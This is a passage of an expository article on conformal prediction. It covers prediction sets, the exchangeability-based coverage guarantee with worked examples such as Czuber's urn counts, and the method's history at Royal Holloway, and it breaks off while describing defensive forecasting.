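# Conformal prediction: the coverage guarantee, its origins, and its use with deep neural networks

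## Prediction sets and the coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring how far to trust a model's predictions. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses beforehand, commonly 90 percent. The model can be anything from a straight-line fit to a large neural network, and the user need not know how it works. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and their colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method between 1996 and 2005. Interest in it has grown rapidly since about 2020, when many machine-learning researchers took it up.

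Neural networks show why the guarantee is needed. In a network that sorts images into categories, the last step, called softmax, turns the network's raw numbers into one positive number per category and makes them add up to 1. A softmax number of 0.9 for "melanoma" does not necessarily mean a nine in ten chance of melanoma, because softmax only gives the numbers the form of probabilities. Training pushes the network to put high numbers on the correct labels of the training images. A large network can do this partly by memorising those images, so its numbers for a new image may be far too high. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains that softmax numbers are attempts to estimate the probability of each category, with no guarantee that the estimates are any good. The obvious way to make a 90 percent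 list is to add categories from the most probable downwards until their numbers total at least 0.9. That list can be relied on to contain the right category at least 90 percent of the time only if the network's numbers are accurate.

Conformal prediction uses the same numbers, but first compares them with the correct answers on examples not used in training.

A *prediction set* is the set of possible answers that a method returns for one input, such as two or three diagnoses for a scan. For numerical outcomes, such as house prices, it is usually an interval. *Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The user controls coverage by choosing the *miscoverage level* α (alpha), the error rate they accept. A 90 percent prediction set has α = 0.1.

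A *nonconformity score* is a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the model. For an image classifier, the score of a category can be one minus its softmax output, so a category with an output of 0.9 scores 0.1 and one with an output of 0.02 scores 0.98. For a model that predicts house prices, the score of a candidate price can be its distance from the predicted price. The user may choose any function of the input and the answer. A poor choice makes the prediction sets larger than necessary but does not reduce their coverage.

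The coverage guarantee's only assumption about the data is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) gives the example of someone who writes each observed value on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to a friend. If the values are exchangeable, the friend can do no better than chance at guessing their original order. With the tiles 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, there are 30 distinguishable orders, each with probability 1/30, and the probability that the last value observed was a 4 is 2/5.

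Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. Tiles drawn from a bag without replacement, each with a different number, are exchangeable but not independent, since once the 3 is drawn it cannot be drawn again. Hourly readings of a river's level during a flood are not exchangeable. The water rises and then falls, so someone given the shuffled readings could restore their order much better than chance, and the first morning's readings would be a poor guide to the peak. Many practical uses also break the assumption, as when a biologist designs proteins unlike any the laboratory has measured.

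### The split conformal algorithm

The original version, *full conformal prediction*, adds each candidate answer to the data in turn and recomputes all the scores every time. Most users instead run *split conformal prediction*, which trains the model only once and has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts. Train the model on the first part, then freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, and compute it for each of the n examples in the second part, the *calibration set*, using the true answer of each.
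3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, put into the prediction set every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Even when the answer can be any number, step 4 usually reduces to a formula. If the score is the distance from the model's prediction, the set is the prediction plus or minus the threshold. For the classifier, the set holds every category whose softmax number is at least one minus the threshold. A network that is often confidently wrong has many calibration scores near 1, which pushes the threshold up to, say, 0.95. Any category with a softmax number of 0.05 or more then goes into the set, so the sets grow to make up for the network's overconfidence.

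The scores are computed on held-out examples, although this leaves less data for training. Tibshirani (2022), in the lecture slides *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, explains that the model has already adapted to its training examples, so its errors on them are not comparable with its error on a new one. In the worst case, the model has memorised the training answers, so every training score is zero, the threshold is zero, and the "90 percent interval" shrinks to a single point.

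Here is the algorithm on real numbers. In 1900 the students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn that held six, numbered 1 to 6, and put each ball back after noting its number. After every 100 draws they wrote down how often ball 1 had come up. Shafer and Vovk reprint the first 19 counts, which are, from smallest to largest:

10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22

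The task is to predict the twentieth count. The model needs no training because simple arithmetic gives its prediction: ball 1 should come up 100/6 times, or about 16.67. The score of a count is its distance from 16.67. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. The count of 10 has the largest score, 6.67, and the two counts of 22 have the next largest, 5.33, so the threshold is 5.33. The prediction set therefore runs from 11.33 to 22, or 12 to 22 in whole numbers, and it contains the actual twentieth count, which was 16.

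At 95 percent, k rises to 19 and the threshold to 6.67, and the set widens to the whole numbers from 10 to 23. Shafer and Vovk get the same range in two other ways. One is full conformal prediction, with the average of the counts as the predictor. The other is a formula that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1935. Fisher's formula assumes that the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which conformal prediction does not require.

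### Why the guarantee holds

To prove the guarantee, suppose first that no two scores are equal. The n calibration scores and the score of the new input's true answer, which is not yet known, make n+1 scores.

The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. Equivalently, at most k−1 calibration scores are lower than the true answer's score, which places it among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.

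Now exchangeability comes in. The model is frozen, so every one of the n+1 scores is the output of the same fixed function on one of n+1 exchangeable examples. The scores are therefore exchangeable too. The score of the new example is as likely to be the smallest as the largest, or to hold any other rank, and each of the n+1 ranks has probability 1/(n+1). The probability of one of the lowest k ranks is therefore

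coverage = k/(n+1).

Coverage is k/(n+1), and k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, so coverage is at least 1−α and less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). With α = 0.1 and 19 calibration scores, k is 18 and coverage is 18/20, exactly 90 percent. With 1,000 scores, k is 901 and coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01 percent.

The n+1 in the formula for k is the *finite-sample correction*, and it matters when data are scarce. With ten calibration scores and a 90 percent target, k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10. With the new score there are eleven, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest ten is 10/11, or 91 percent. Without the correction, k would be 9 and coverage only 9/11, or 82 percent.

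With eight calibration examples, the rule gives k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. Using the largest as the threshold would guarantee coverage of only 8/9, about 89 percent. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so that the prediction set contains every possible answer. In general, a finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, so the minimum is 9 examples for 90 percent sets, 19 for 95 percent sets, and 99 for 99 percent sets.

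Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage is still at least 1−α when scores can tie, but may exceed it by more than 1/(n+1). Czuber's counts can produce ties because whole numbers often repeat. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to each score breaks the ties and restores the upper limit of 1−α+1/(n+1).

The argument does not depend on the distribution of the data or the quality of the model, and the result is exact for small n as well as large. Angelopoulos and Bates address the objection that this sounds too good to be true. Suppose the scores are pure random noise. The guarantee still holds, because the threshold makes the prediction set large enough to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, but the set is useless because it is a random selection of the possible answers.

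The argument for the coverage guarantee requires that the calibration examples and the new example be treated alike, and a user can violate this condition without noticing. For example, she might train two models and keep the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set. This choice favours the model that happened to do well on those examples, and it takes no account of the new one. The 90 percent guarantee then no longer holds, even though the data themselves are exchangeable, a case that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise. The user can avoid the problem by choosing between models on other data.

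### What the 90 percent averages over

The probability in the guarantee is taken over the draws of both the calibration set and the new example, so it describes the procedure before anyone has seen any data. Shafer and Vovk explain this through betting. Before the data arrive, a person can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95 percent set will contain the truth, but she may want to withdraw the offer afterwards. Suppose there are only two possible labels. If both score above the threshold, the prediction set is empty and certainly wrong. If the set contains both labels, it is certainly right. Although the procedure is right 95 percent of the time, neither of these sets has a 95 percent chance of being right.

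*Marginal coverage* is coverage averaged over the calibration data and all test inputs. *Conditional coverage* is coverage for a particular input or group of inputs, such as patients over 70. The proof establishes only marginal coverage. Without further assumptions, no method can ensure conditional coverage for every input and still return useful sets.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, which matters to anyone who calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for years, because their coverage may be below 90 percent. The urn's probabilities are known, so we can calculate that a fresh count falls between 12 and 22 with probability about 86 percent. This is consistent with the guarantee. Czuber's first 19 counts were a slightly unlucky calibration set, and some other sets of 19 would have given wider intervals and higher coverage. Averaged over all such sets, coverage is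 at least 90 percent.

Long-run coverage depends on which calibration examples were drawn, and Vovk first derived its distribution. If scores do not tie, replacing each score with the share of the population that scores no higher gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The long-run coverage of a fixed threshold is the threshold's share, so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. It therefore follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, whose mean is k/(n+1), as in the proof. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many examples.

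The table gives the figures for α = 0.1 and scores without ties.

| Calibration examples (n) | Threshold (k-th smallest score) | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none: the set holds everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9th | 90% | 9 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18th | 90% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3 points | 5.5% |
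| 1,000 | 901st | 90.01% | 1 point | under 0.01% |

At n = 19 the distribution of coverage has a long lower tail. Somewhat more than half of all calibration sets give coverage above 90 percent, but about one in twelve gives less than 80 percent. At n = 1,000 coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) simulates the same effect by repeatedly training and calibrating a simple model on fresh synthetic data and measuring coverage each time. With 1,000 calibration examples, the spread was small enough for the marginal guarantee to describe the coverage a single user would get.

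The Beta law requires a little more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws from one distribution, and point out that under exchangeability alone the coverage of one calibration set need not be close to 90 percent, however large the set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) measures how far the actual distribution of coverage is from the Beta distribution when the data are not independent draws. The paper is motivated by the fact that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the coverage distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a user gets a calibration set with poor coverage.

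A user who finds this too risky can ask for a stronger guarantee, for example a 95 percent chance that her own calibration set gives coverage of at least 90 percent. The Beta distribution determines how much higher her threshold must be. With 1,000 examples, she should use roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) presents this calculation as a "Small-Sample Beta Correction", which finds the least conservative threshold that meets such a request. With 19 examples, even the largest score is not enough, because there is a 13.5 percent chance (0.9 to the power 19) that all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90 percent of the population, and then the largest covers less than 90 percent. This request needs at least 29 examples, compared with nine for the marginal guarantee.

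### Coverage is cheap, so size matters too

A procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible answer 90 percent of the time and the empty set the other 10 percent has exactly 90 percent coverage. Coverage alone is therefore not enough to judge a method, so we also need to consider *efficiency*, meaning how small the prediction sets are at a given coverage.

A more accurate model makes conformal prediction more efficient, meaning that its intervals are shorter. Tibshirani reports simulations in which he and his colleagues applied conformal prediction to five learning methods, from simple linear ones to random forests (averages of many decision trees), with 200 examples and 2,000 features per example. Coverage was almost exactly 90 percent for every method in every setting, but methods with higher prediction error gave longer intervals. A bad model's intervals include stretches of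 values that the outcome hardly ever takes, which add length but barely affect coverage.

The choice of nonconformity score also affects the length of the intervals, even when the model stays the same. In one of Tibshirani's examples, the outcome is much noisier for some inputs than for others. Using the distance from the prediction as the score gives intervals of the same length everywhere, with an average of 1.247. Dividing each distance by an estimate of the local noise makes the intervals shorter where the outcome is easy to predict, and the average length falls by about 11 percent, to 1.105. Coverage was 89.7 percent with the first score and 89.9 percent with the second.

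Shafer and Vovk compare three scores for classification, using full conformal prediction. Their data are measurements of 100 iris flowers, 50 from each of two species, and the task is to predict the species from the length of the sepal, one of the outer leaves of the flower. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers and predicted the species of the last flower in each sample from the other 24, aiming for 92 percent coverage. A score based on a flower's distance from the average of its species gave a set containing only the correct species 441 times. A score that compared a flower with its nearest neighbours did so 164 times, and one based on the best dividing band between the species did so 195 times. Most of the other sets contained both species, which guarantees that the correct one is included but doesn't help identify the flower. The two less efficient scores had higher coverage than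 the first, 96 percent against 92, because they produced many ties.

Average size is also an incomplete measure. Zwart examines the case of two labels, where a prediction set can contain only the first label, only the second, both or neither. Coverage fixes only the total share of misses, which can be wrong single labels or empty sets. For example, two screening tools could both have 90 percent coverage. The first always returns a single label, and is wrong for one patient in ten. The second returns the correct single label for 60 percent of patients, both labels for 30 percent and nothing for the remaining 10 percent. It never returns a wrong single label, but it leaves the doctor to sort out four patients in ten. Which tool is better depends on how much time the doctor has and how much harm a wrong label does, and coverage measures neither.

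Zwart proposes measuring these things directly. After calibration, the user fixes the threshold, applies the rule to labelled examples not used in training or calibration, and counts how often each of the four outcomes occurs for each true label. The user can then calculate from these counts how often the rule gives a definite answer, how often it refers the case to a person, and how often it gives a wrong definite answer.

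## Royal Holloway, 1996 to 2005: the origin of the method and its tests on handwritten digits

Conformal prediction grew out of the question of what makes a sequence of data look random. In the 1960s, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its axioms in 1933, looked for a definition of randomness that would apply to a single finite sequence, such as 0110100110. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) recalls becoming Kolmogorov's student in Moscow in 1980. The problem Kolmogorov offered him didn't appeal to him, so he chose to study the difference between assuming that the examples in a finite sequence are independent draws from one distribution and assuming only that they are exchangeable.

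For infinite sequences, exchangeability is practically equivalent to independent draws from one distribution, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. For finite sequences the two assumptions can differ greatly. Ten tiles numbered 1 to 10 and drawn from a bag without replacement form an exchangeable sequence that never repeats a number. Ten independent draws from any one distribution over those numbers would all be different with probability at most 10!/10¹⁰, about 0.04 percent.

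Vovk met Gammerman at a conference in Barcelona in March 1995. Gammerman was about to become head of computer science at Royal Holloway and wanted to build a machine-learning group. He hired Vladimir Vapnik part-time and then Vovk, who arrived in June 1996. Vapnik was developing a classification method called the support vector machine. The three talked at length that summer. Vapnik relied so heavily on the assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution that he often did not mention it, which at first made his arguments hard for Vovk to follow. Vovk had thought the assumption narrow, but he came to see it as the most fundamental one in machine learning. He already knew how to measure how badly a sequence violates it.

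### Trying out each possible answer

Suppose we have many correctly labelled images of handwritten 2s and 7s, and a new image that is plainly a 7. We try both labels for the new image. If we call it a 7, the whole sequence looks ordinary. If we call it a 2, the sequence contains one very odd example, and it is the last one. That would be a remarkable coincidence if every order were equally probable, so we reject the label 2. In general, a candidate answer is implausible if adding it makes the whole sequence look untypical.

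Kolmogorov's theory, in Per Martin-Löf's 1966 form, includes an ideal measure of how typical a sequence is. A *randomness test* assigns each sequence a number between 0 and 1. For independent draws from any one distribution, the probability of getting a number of ε or less must be at most ε. One test might detect long runs of the same value, another a repeating pattern. Martin-Löf proved that there is a best test, whose values are as small as those of any other test up to a constant factor. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007) describes an ideal predictor that completes the sequence with each possible label, applies the best test, and keeps the labels whose value is not small.

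This predictor cannot be computed. A program can search for patterns and keep lowering its estimate, but it can never confirm that it has found them all. The constant factor is also unknown. Kolmogorov guessed that it would amount to hundreds of bits for natural choices, and even 100 bits is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Vovk had faced this difficulty in earlier work, where he used Kolmogorov's theory to understand a problem clearly and then removed the uncomputable parts. Here that meant replacing the best test with a computable one.

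### The first version: support vectors and lottery tickets

Gammerman announced the first computable version of the method in his inaugural lecture on 11 December 1996, since reprinted with added remarks in *Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025). Vovk worked on the lecture with him, mainly on the section describing this version. The paper, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik), appeared in 1998 and was reposted in 2013.

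A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The examples at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of it, determine the boundary and are called *support vectors*. Deleting the other examples would not move the boundary. Vapnik had found that support vectors typically made up 3 to 5 percent of a data set.

The method trains two machines, one with the new image labelled 2 and one with it labelled 7. The new image must be a support vector in at least one of them, since it cannot lie on both sides of the boundary. Suppose the machine with the label 2 has s support vectors among n+1 examples, and each support vector wins a prize of (n+1)/s pounds while the others win nothing. The average prize is then £1. If the label 2 is right and the examples are exchangeable, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n+1 examples,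 so it holds a £1 ticket in a fair lottery. With 801 examples and 80 support vectors, the prize is about £10. The chance of winning that much in a fair lottery is at most one in ten, so if the new image wins, we can reject the label 2 with 90 percent confidence.

Statisticians now call such a prize an *e-value*. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the assumption being tested is true, so a large value is evidence against the assumption. The 1998 paper was mainly about e-values, although the term did not exist yet. Vovk once called them i-values, for "integral", but now prefers "e", for "expectation".

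Gammerman and colleagues tested the method on 16-by-16-pixel images that the US Postal Service had collected. They trained on 800 images and used the method to tell 2s from 7s in another 100. It made five errors and left one image undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. They explained that their rule chose the label that gave the highest confidence. The method trained two machines for each new image, one with each possible label. When the image was a support vector in both, the rule rejected the label whose machine had fewer support vectors, which was usually the correct label.

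They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the lottery only to attach a confidence to each. The confidences, which measured the evidence against the rejected label, were all between 88 and 92 percent and did not single out the one error. A second number measured how well the sequence fitted the better of the two labels. It was 1 for 93 of the images, all classified correctly, and averaged 0.09 for the remaining handful, which included the error.

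### Conformal p-values

The first version treated all support vectors alike. About 80 of the 801 examples were support vectors, so the method could not reject any label with much more than 90 percent confidence, however odd that label made the new image look. In 1999 the group replaced the yes-or-no score with a graded one, the weight each example receives when a support vector machine is trained. This weight measures how strongly the example affects the boundary, and it is largest for the examples that fit worst. *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, 1999) set out the general theory, and *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) described the algorithm for support vector machines. Vovk regards the first of these papers as the introduction of conformal prediction proper.

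The *conformal p-value* of a candidate answer is the share of examples, including the new one, that are at least as nonconforming as the new one:

p = (number of i with sᵢ ≥ sₙ₊₁) / (n+1),

where s₁, …, sₙ are the nonconformity scores of the earlier examples and sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new example with the candidate answer.

Czuber's 19 counts of balls from the previous section, which add up to 314, can serve as an example. The score of a count is its distance from the average of all 20 numbers, the 19 counts and the candidate. For a candidate of 23, the average is 337/20 = 16.85, so the candidate's score is 6.15. One earlier count, the 10, has a higher score, 6.85. Two of the 20 scores are therefore at least as large as the candidate's, and p = 2/20 = 0.10. For a candidate of 24, the average is 16.9. The candidate's score is 7.1 and the score of the 10 is 6.9, so only the candidate's own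 score is at least 7.1, and p = 1/20 = 0.05.

A candidate of 60 also gets a p-value of 1/20, because the new example is always counted among those at least as strange as itself. With 19 earlier examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/20, so the method cannot rule out any candidate, including 60, at 99 percent confidence.

*Full conformal prediction* turns these p-values into a prediction set:

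1. Add the new input to the data with one candidate answer.
2. Train the model on all n+1 examples and compute all n+1 scores.
3. Keep the candidate if its p-value is greater than α.
4. Repeat for every other candidate.

For Czuber's counts at α = 0.05, this drops 9 and 24 and keeps the values from 10 to 23, the range reported earlier.

The guarantee holds for the same reason as in the split version, even though the model has seen every example. The only requirement is that swapping two examples swaps their scores and leaves the other scores unchanged. The true answer's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores. Overfitting does not break the guarantee, because the model overfits the new example as much as the old ones.

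Statisticians had worked out special cases of the method long before. Fisher's 1935 interval, which gave the same whole numbers for Czuber's counts, is the average of the earlier observations plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Fisher assumed a normal distribution, but the statisticians who later developed *tolerance regions* did not. In the simplest case, the interval from the smallest to the largest of 19 observations contains the twentieth with probability 18/20 for any continuous distribution. Donald Fraser published a more flexible version in 1951, and Gammerman and colleagues noted that their own scheme included his procedure. The Royal Holloway researchers were new in building the score from a machine-learning algorithm, so that the method could handle images with 256 pixels.

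### Confidence and credibility

A user who does not want to fix α in advance can look at the p-values themselves. Gammerman and Vovk give these for two images of a 6, using a support vector machine trained on 7,291 postal images:

| Candidate digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
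| Second image | 0.32% | 0.38% | 1.07% | 0.67% | 1.43% | 0.67% | 0.38% | 0.33% | 0.73% | 0.78% |

The 0.01 percent entries are the smallest possible p-value, 1/7,292. The predicted digit is the one with the highest p-value. *Confidence* is one minus the second-highest p-value, and it is high when every other digit is implausible. *Credibility* is the highest p-value, and it is low when even the best digit fits badly. For the first image, the prediction is 6, with confidence 99.89 percent and credibility 100 percent. For the second, the prediction is 4, which is wrong. Its confidence is 98.93 percent, but its credibility is only 1.43 percent. The 95 percent prediction set for the second image is empty, and the 99 percent set contains 2 and 4.

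In the discussion published with the article, Alexey Chervonenkis, who had developed much of statistical learning theory with Vapnik, objected to this definition of confidence. He proposed using the difference between the two highest p-values instead, which is only 0.36 percent for the second image. This number would be harder to misread, but a small difference can mean either that two digits both fit well or that none does, and a user may want to know which.

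Saunders and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a machine to tell 8s from all other digits. It misclassified three of 100 test images. All three errors had confidence between 95 and 99 percent but credibility below 5 percent. They also checked whether choosing the label with the highest p-value made predictions less accurate, using 20,000 runs, each with a fresh random training set of 2s and 7s and one test image. With 20 training images, their method made 640 errors and an ordinary support vector machine made 522. With 200, the counts were 186 and 191.

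The p-values also give nested sets, one for each confidence level, which suits medical diagnosis. Gammerman and Vovk show the p-values of nine possible diagnoses for a patient with acute abdominal pain. At 90 percent confidence the set contains only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 95 percent it also contains cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and at 99 percent it contains five diagnoses.

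### Predicting one example after another

The guarantee described so far covers one prediction. In the *on-line* setting, the method predicts each label in turn, then learns the true label and adds it to the data before predicting the next. In 2002 Vovk proved that the errors do not come in clusters, even though the data sets behind successive predictions overlap almost completely.

The theorem needs a small change to the p-value, because ties make the original version slightly too cautious. Examples that tie with the new one, including the new one itself, no longer count fully. They count as a random fraction η, drawn afresh at each step and evenly spread between 0 and 1:

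p = (number of i with sᵢ > sₙ₊₁ + η × number of i with sᵢ = sₙ₊₁) / (n+1).

For Czuber's candidate of 24, this gives a random value between 0 and 1/20. With this change, if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of an error is exactly α at every step and errors at different steps are independent, so the long-run error rate is α.

To see why, suppose we know everything that happened after step 100, and which examples came up in the first 100 steps but not their order. We can then work out every later error, because the method ignores the order of its training data. But each of the 100 examples is equally likely to have come last, so the p-value at step 100 is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error there is still α.

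The on-line guarantee is stronger than the one the split method gives when it is calibrated once. The split method's long-run coverage then depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set, while on-line coverage converges to 1−α. Fisher's interval has the same on-line property, but Shafer and Vovk say that nobody noticed it before the work on conformal prediction because textbook authors imagined making only one prediction from each data set.

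The on-line method requires the user to learn the true labels. Gammerman and Vovk point out that a mail-sorting centre where a person checked every postcode would not need the algorithm. But the error rate still converges to α if a person labels only every tenth item, or labels items late. It fails to converge if the gaps between labels grow in proportion to the time elapsed, for example if labels arrive only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

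### The postal digits

Gammerman and Vovk ran the on-line method on all 9,298 images in the full US Postal Service data set. Their nearest-neighbour score was the distance from an image to the nearest image with the same label, divided by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. An image labelled 2 scores above 1 if it is closer to some 7 than to any other 2.

The number of errors grew in a nearly straight line, at a rate of about 20 percent for 80 percent sets, 5 percent for 95 percent sets and 1 percent for 99 percent sets. This agrees with the theorem, which predicts about 465 errors for the 95 percent sets, give or take 21. The researchers had shuffled the images first, so the result is not evidence that postal data are exchangeable. The size of the sets is more informative, because no theorem guarantees it. At 97.5 percent confidence, about 2.5 percent of the sets missed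 the correct digit and only about 3 percent contained more than one digit. Most of the rest contained only the correct digit. At the time, some of the tightest error bounds in learning theory were above 100 percent even for fairly clean data.

Vovk (2002), in *Universal Well-Calibrated Algorithm for On-line Classification*, ran the method on the same images at 99 and 95 percent. Most sets contained one digit at both levels. At 95 percent, sets with several digits almost stopped appearing after a while, and empty sets appeared instead. Guessing the label of the nearest neighbour is wrong for only 2.2 percent of these images, so a method that must be wrong 5 percent of the time makes additional errors by giving empty sets to images that fit no digit well. Vovk treats these empty sets as useful warnings. He also constructed a predictor that in the long run produces no more multi-label sets than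 any other method with the same guarantee, whatever the distribution. The error guarantee holds from the first step, but this optimality holds only in the limit, and Vovk does not say how quickly the predictor approaches it.

Tests on the digits cannot show what happens when the user's model is wrong, because nobody knows the true model for handwriting. Gammerman and Vovk therefore report an experiment with artificial data, in which each outcome was a weighted sum of five inputs plus normal noise. They compared conformal prediction with the Bayesian method that is optimal when its assumptions about the weights are true. When the assumptions were correct, the two methods produced intervals of about the same width. They then gave both methods the false assumption that the weights were typically 1 percent of their real size. The Bayesian intervals stayed narrow, so a user would see no sign of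 a problem, but those labelled 90 percent contained only about 15 percent of the outcomes. The conformal intervals still had the stated coverage and became much wider, which a user would notice.

### The cost of recomputing everything

Full conformal prediction trains a new model for every candidate answer to every test input. The usual split of the postal data has 2,007 test images, each with ten candidate digits, so using a support vector machine would mean solving at least 20,070 separate training problems. Labelling several new images jointly takes even more computation, because with two classes and k new images there are 2ᵏ combinations to try. Saunders and colleagues called this impractical from about k = 7.

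When the outcome is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so they can't be tested one by one. For some simple models, though, the scores depend on the candidate simply enough that algebra gives the whole prediction set at once. Researchers had done this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small.

The general solution to repeated training came in 2002. *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition* credits Papadopoulos and colleagues with an "inductive" version for regression, and Vovk used the same idea in his on-line work that year. This inductive version is the split method described in the previous section. For the postal images, it needs one training run instead of 20,070, but the model learns from fewer examples, so the prediction sets may be larger. Training once was the only realistic option for the large neural networks that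 came later.

### Would a stronger assumption give smaller sets?

Most machine learning assumes independent draws, while conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability. The two assumptions can differ as much as they do for the ten numbered tiles, so it seemed possible that a better method could use the stronger assumption of independence to rule out many more wrong answers. Gammerman and colleagues left this question open in 1998.

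Vovk and colleagues gave a partial answer in 1999, for two labels. Suppose the true data look like independent draws from some distribution, and change that distribution slightly so that each label is flipped with probability 1/(n+1). Under the new distribution, the true data with only the last label flipped are less probable than the unflipped data by a factor of roughly n+1, so they are not very surprising. Therefore no test that is valid for all independent draws can give the wrong label a p-value much smaller than 1/(n+1), and conformal p-values already reach that level.

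Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman then proved a much fuller result. It first appeared in December 2002 as a Royal Holloway technical report co-written with Vovk, who withdrew before the final version because the exposition had become too technical for him. They showed that when there are few possible labels, conformal prediction can do almost as well as any method that assumes independent draws. If such a method rejects a wrong label, a conformal method also rejects it, though perhaps less firmly, unless the true data do not look like independent draws.

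The original theorem contains the unknown constants of Kolmogorov's theory, so strictly it has no practical consequences. Vovk's 2025 paper gives a version without them. For any method that is valid for independent draws, ignores the order of its training examples and reports an e-value against each label, there is a conformal method whose e-values against wrong labels are smaller by a factor of at most 2.718 times (the number of labels minus one), again provided that the true data look like independent draws. This factor is 2.7 for two labels and about 24 for ten digits.

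For a thousand labels the factor is about 2,700, so the result is not very informative. Vovk shows that a loss that grows with the number of labels is hard to avoid in this kind of argument. If there are enough possible labels, a wrong label can encode all the other labels in the data. Independent draws would almost never produce such a coincidence, but the data could still be exchangeable.

### The book and the tutorial

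Glenn Shafer of Rutgers University joined this work late. He had worked with Vovk on a theory of probability based on betting, and he is an author of one of the nine working papers listed on the group's old project page, a 2004 paper on probability forecasts. His main contributions to conformal prediction were two expositions he co-wrote. The first was *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), the book that grew out of the working papers. The working papers had called the method the "transductive confidence machine", which was later renamed "conformal predictor". Vovk and Shafer also worked on defensive forecasting, which came after the first version of conformal prediction in 1996 and is not its source.

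The second was the 2008 tutorial, which made the method easier to learn. The book first explains conformal prediction for independent draws and then points out that exchangeability is enough. In the tutorial, Shafer and Vovk assume only exchangeability from the start, because they thought this would make the logic as clear as possible. They also explain exchangeability in terms of bets and work through small data sets by hand, such as Czuber's counts and the iris flowers.

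## Defensive forecasting and intervals for changing data

Defensive forecasting makes no assumption about the data. It appeared nearly eight years after the first version of conformal prediction, though it is easily mistaken for that method's predecessor. The Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers* on probability and finance include a paper on randomised forecasting from June 2003 and "Defensive forecasting" from September 2004. Vovk and Shafer wrote the 2004 paper with Akimichi Takemura of the University of Tokyo.

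The theory behind defensive forecasting is older than conformal prediction. Before he joined Royal Holloway, Vovk was working on *game-theoretic probability*, which tests probabilities by betting against them. In that work, he removed the uncomputable parts of Kolmogorov's theory, as he later did for conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction and defensive forecasting start from different ideas about what a probability means. In 1933 Kolmogorov gave two principles for connecting probabilities with the real world. By Principle A, if the same conditions recur many times, an event's frequency will be close to its probability. By Principle B, an event with a very small probability will not happen on a single trial. Vovk traces the book on conformal prediction to Principle A and his books on game-theoretic probability to Principle B. Conformal prediction therefore needs data that are in some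 sense repetitions of one another, while the guarantees of defensive forecasting hold even if an opponent chooses the data.

### Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes forecasting as a game. The forecasts are for events that either happen (1) or do not (0), such as rain on a given day. Each round has four moves.

1. Reality announces some background information, such as today's weather map.
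2. Skeptic announces how many tickets he will buy at each price Forecaster might set. We write S(p) for the number at price p.
3. Forecaster announces a probability p, which becomes the price of a ticket.
4. Reality announces the outcome y. Each ticket pays 1 if the event happened and nothing otherwise.

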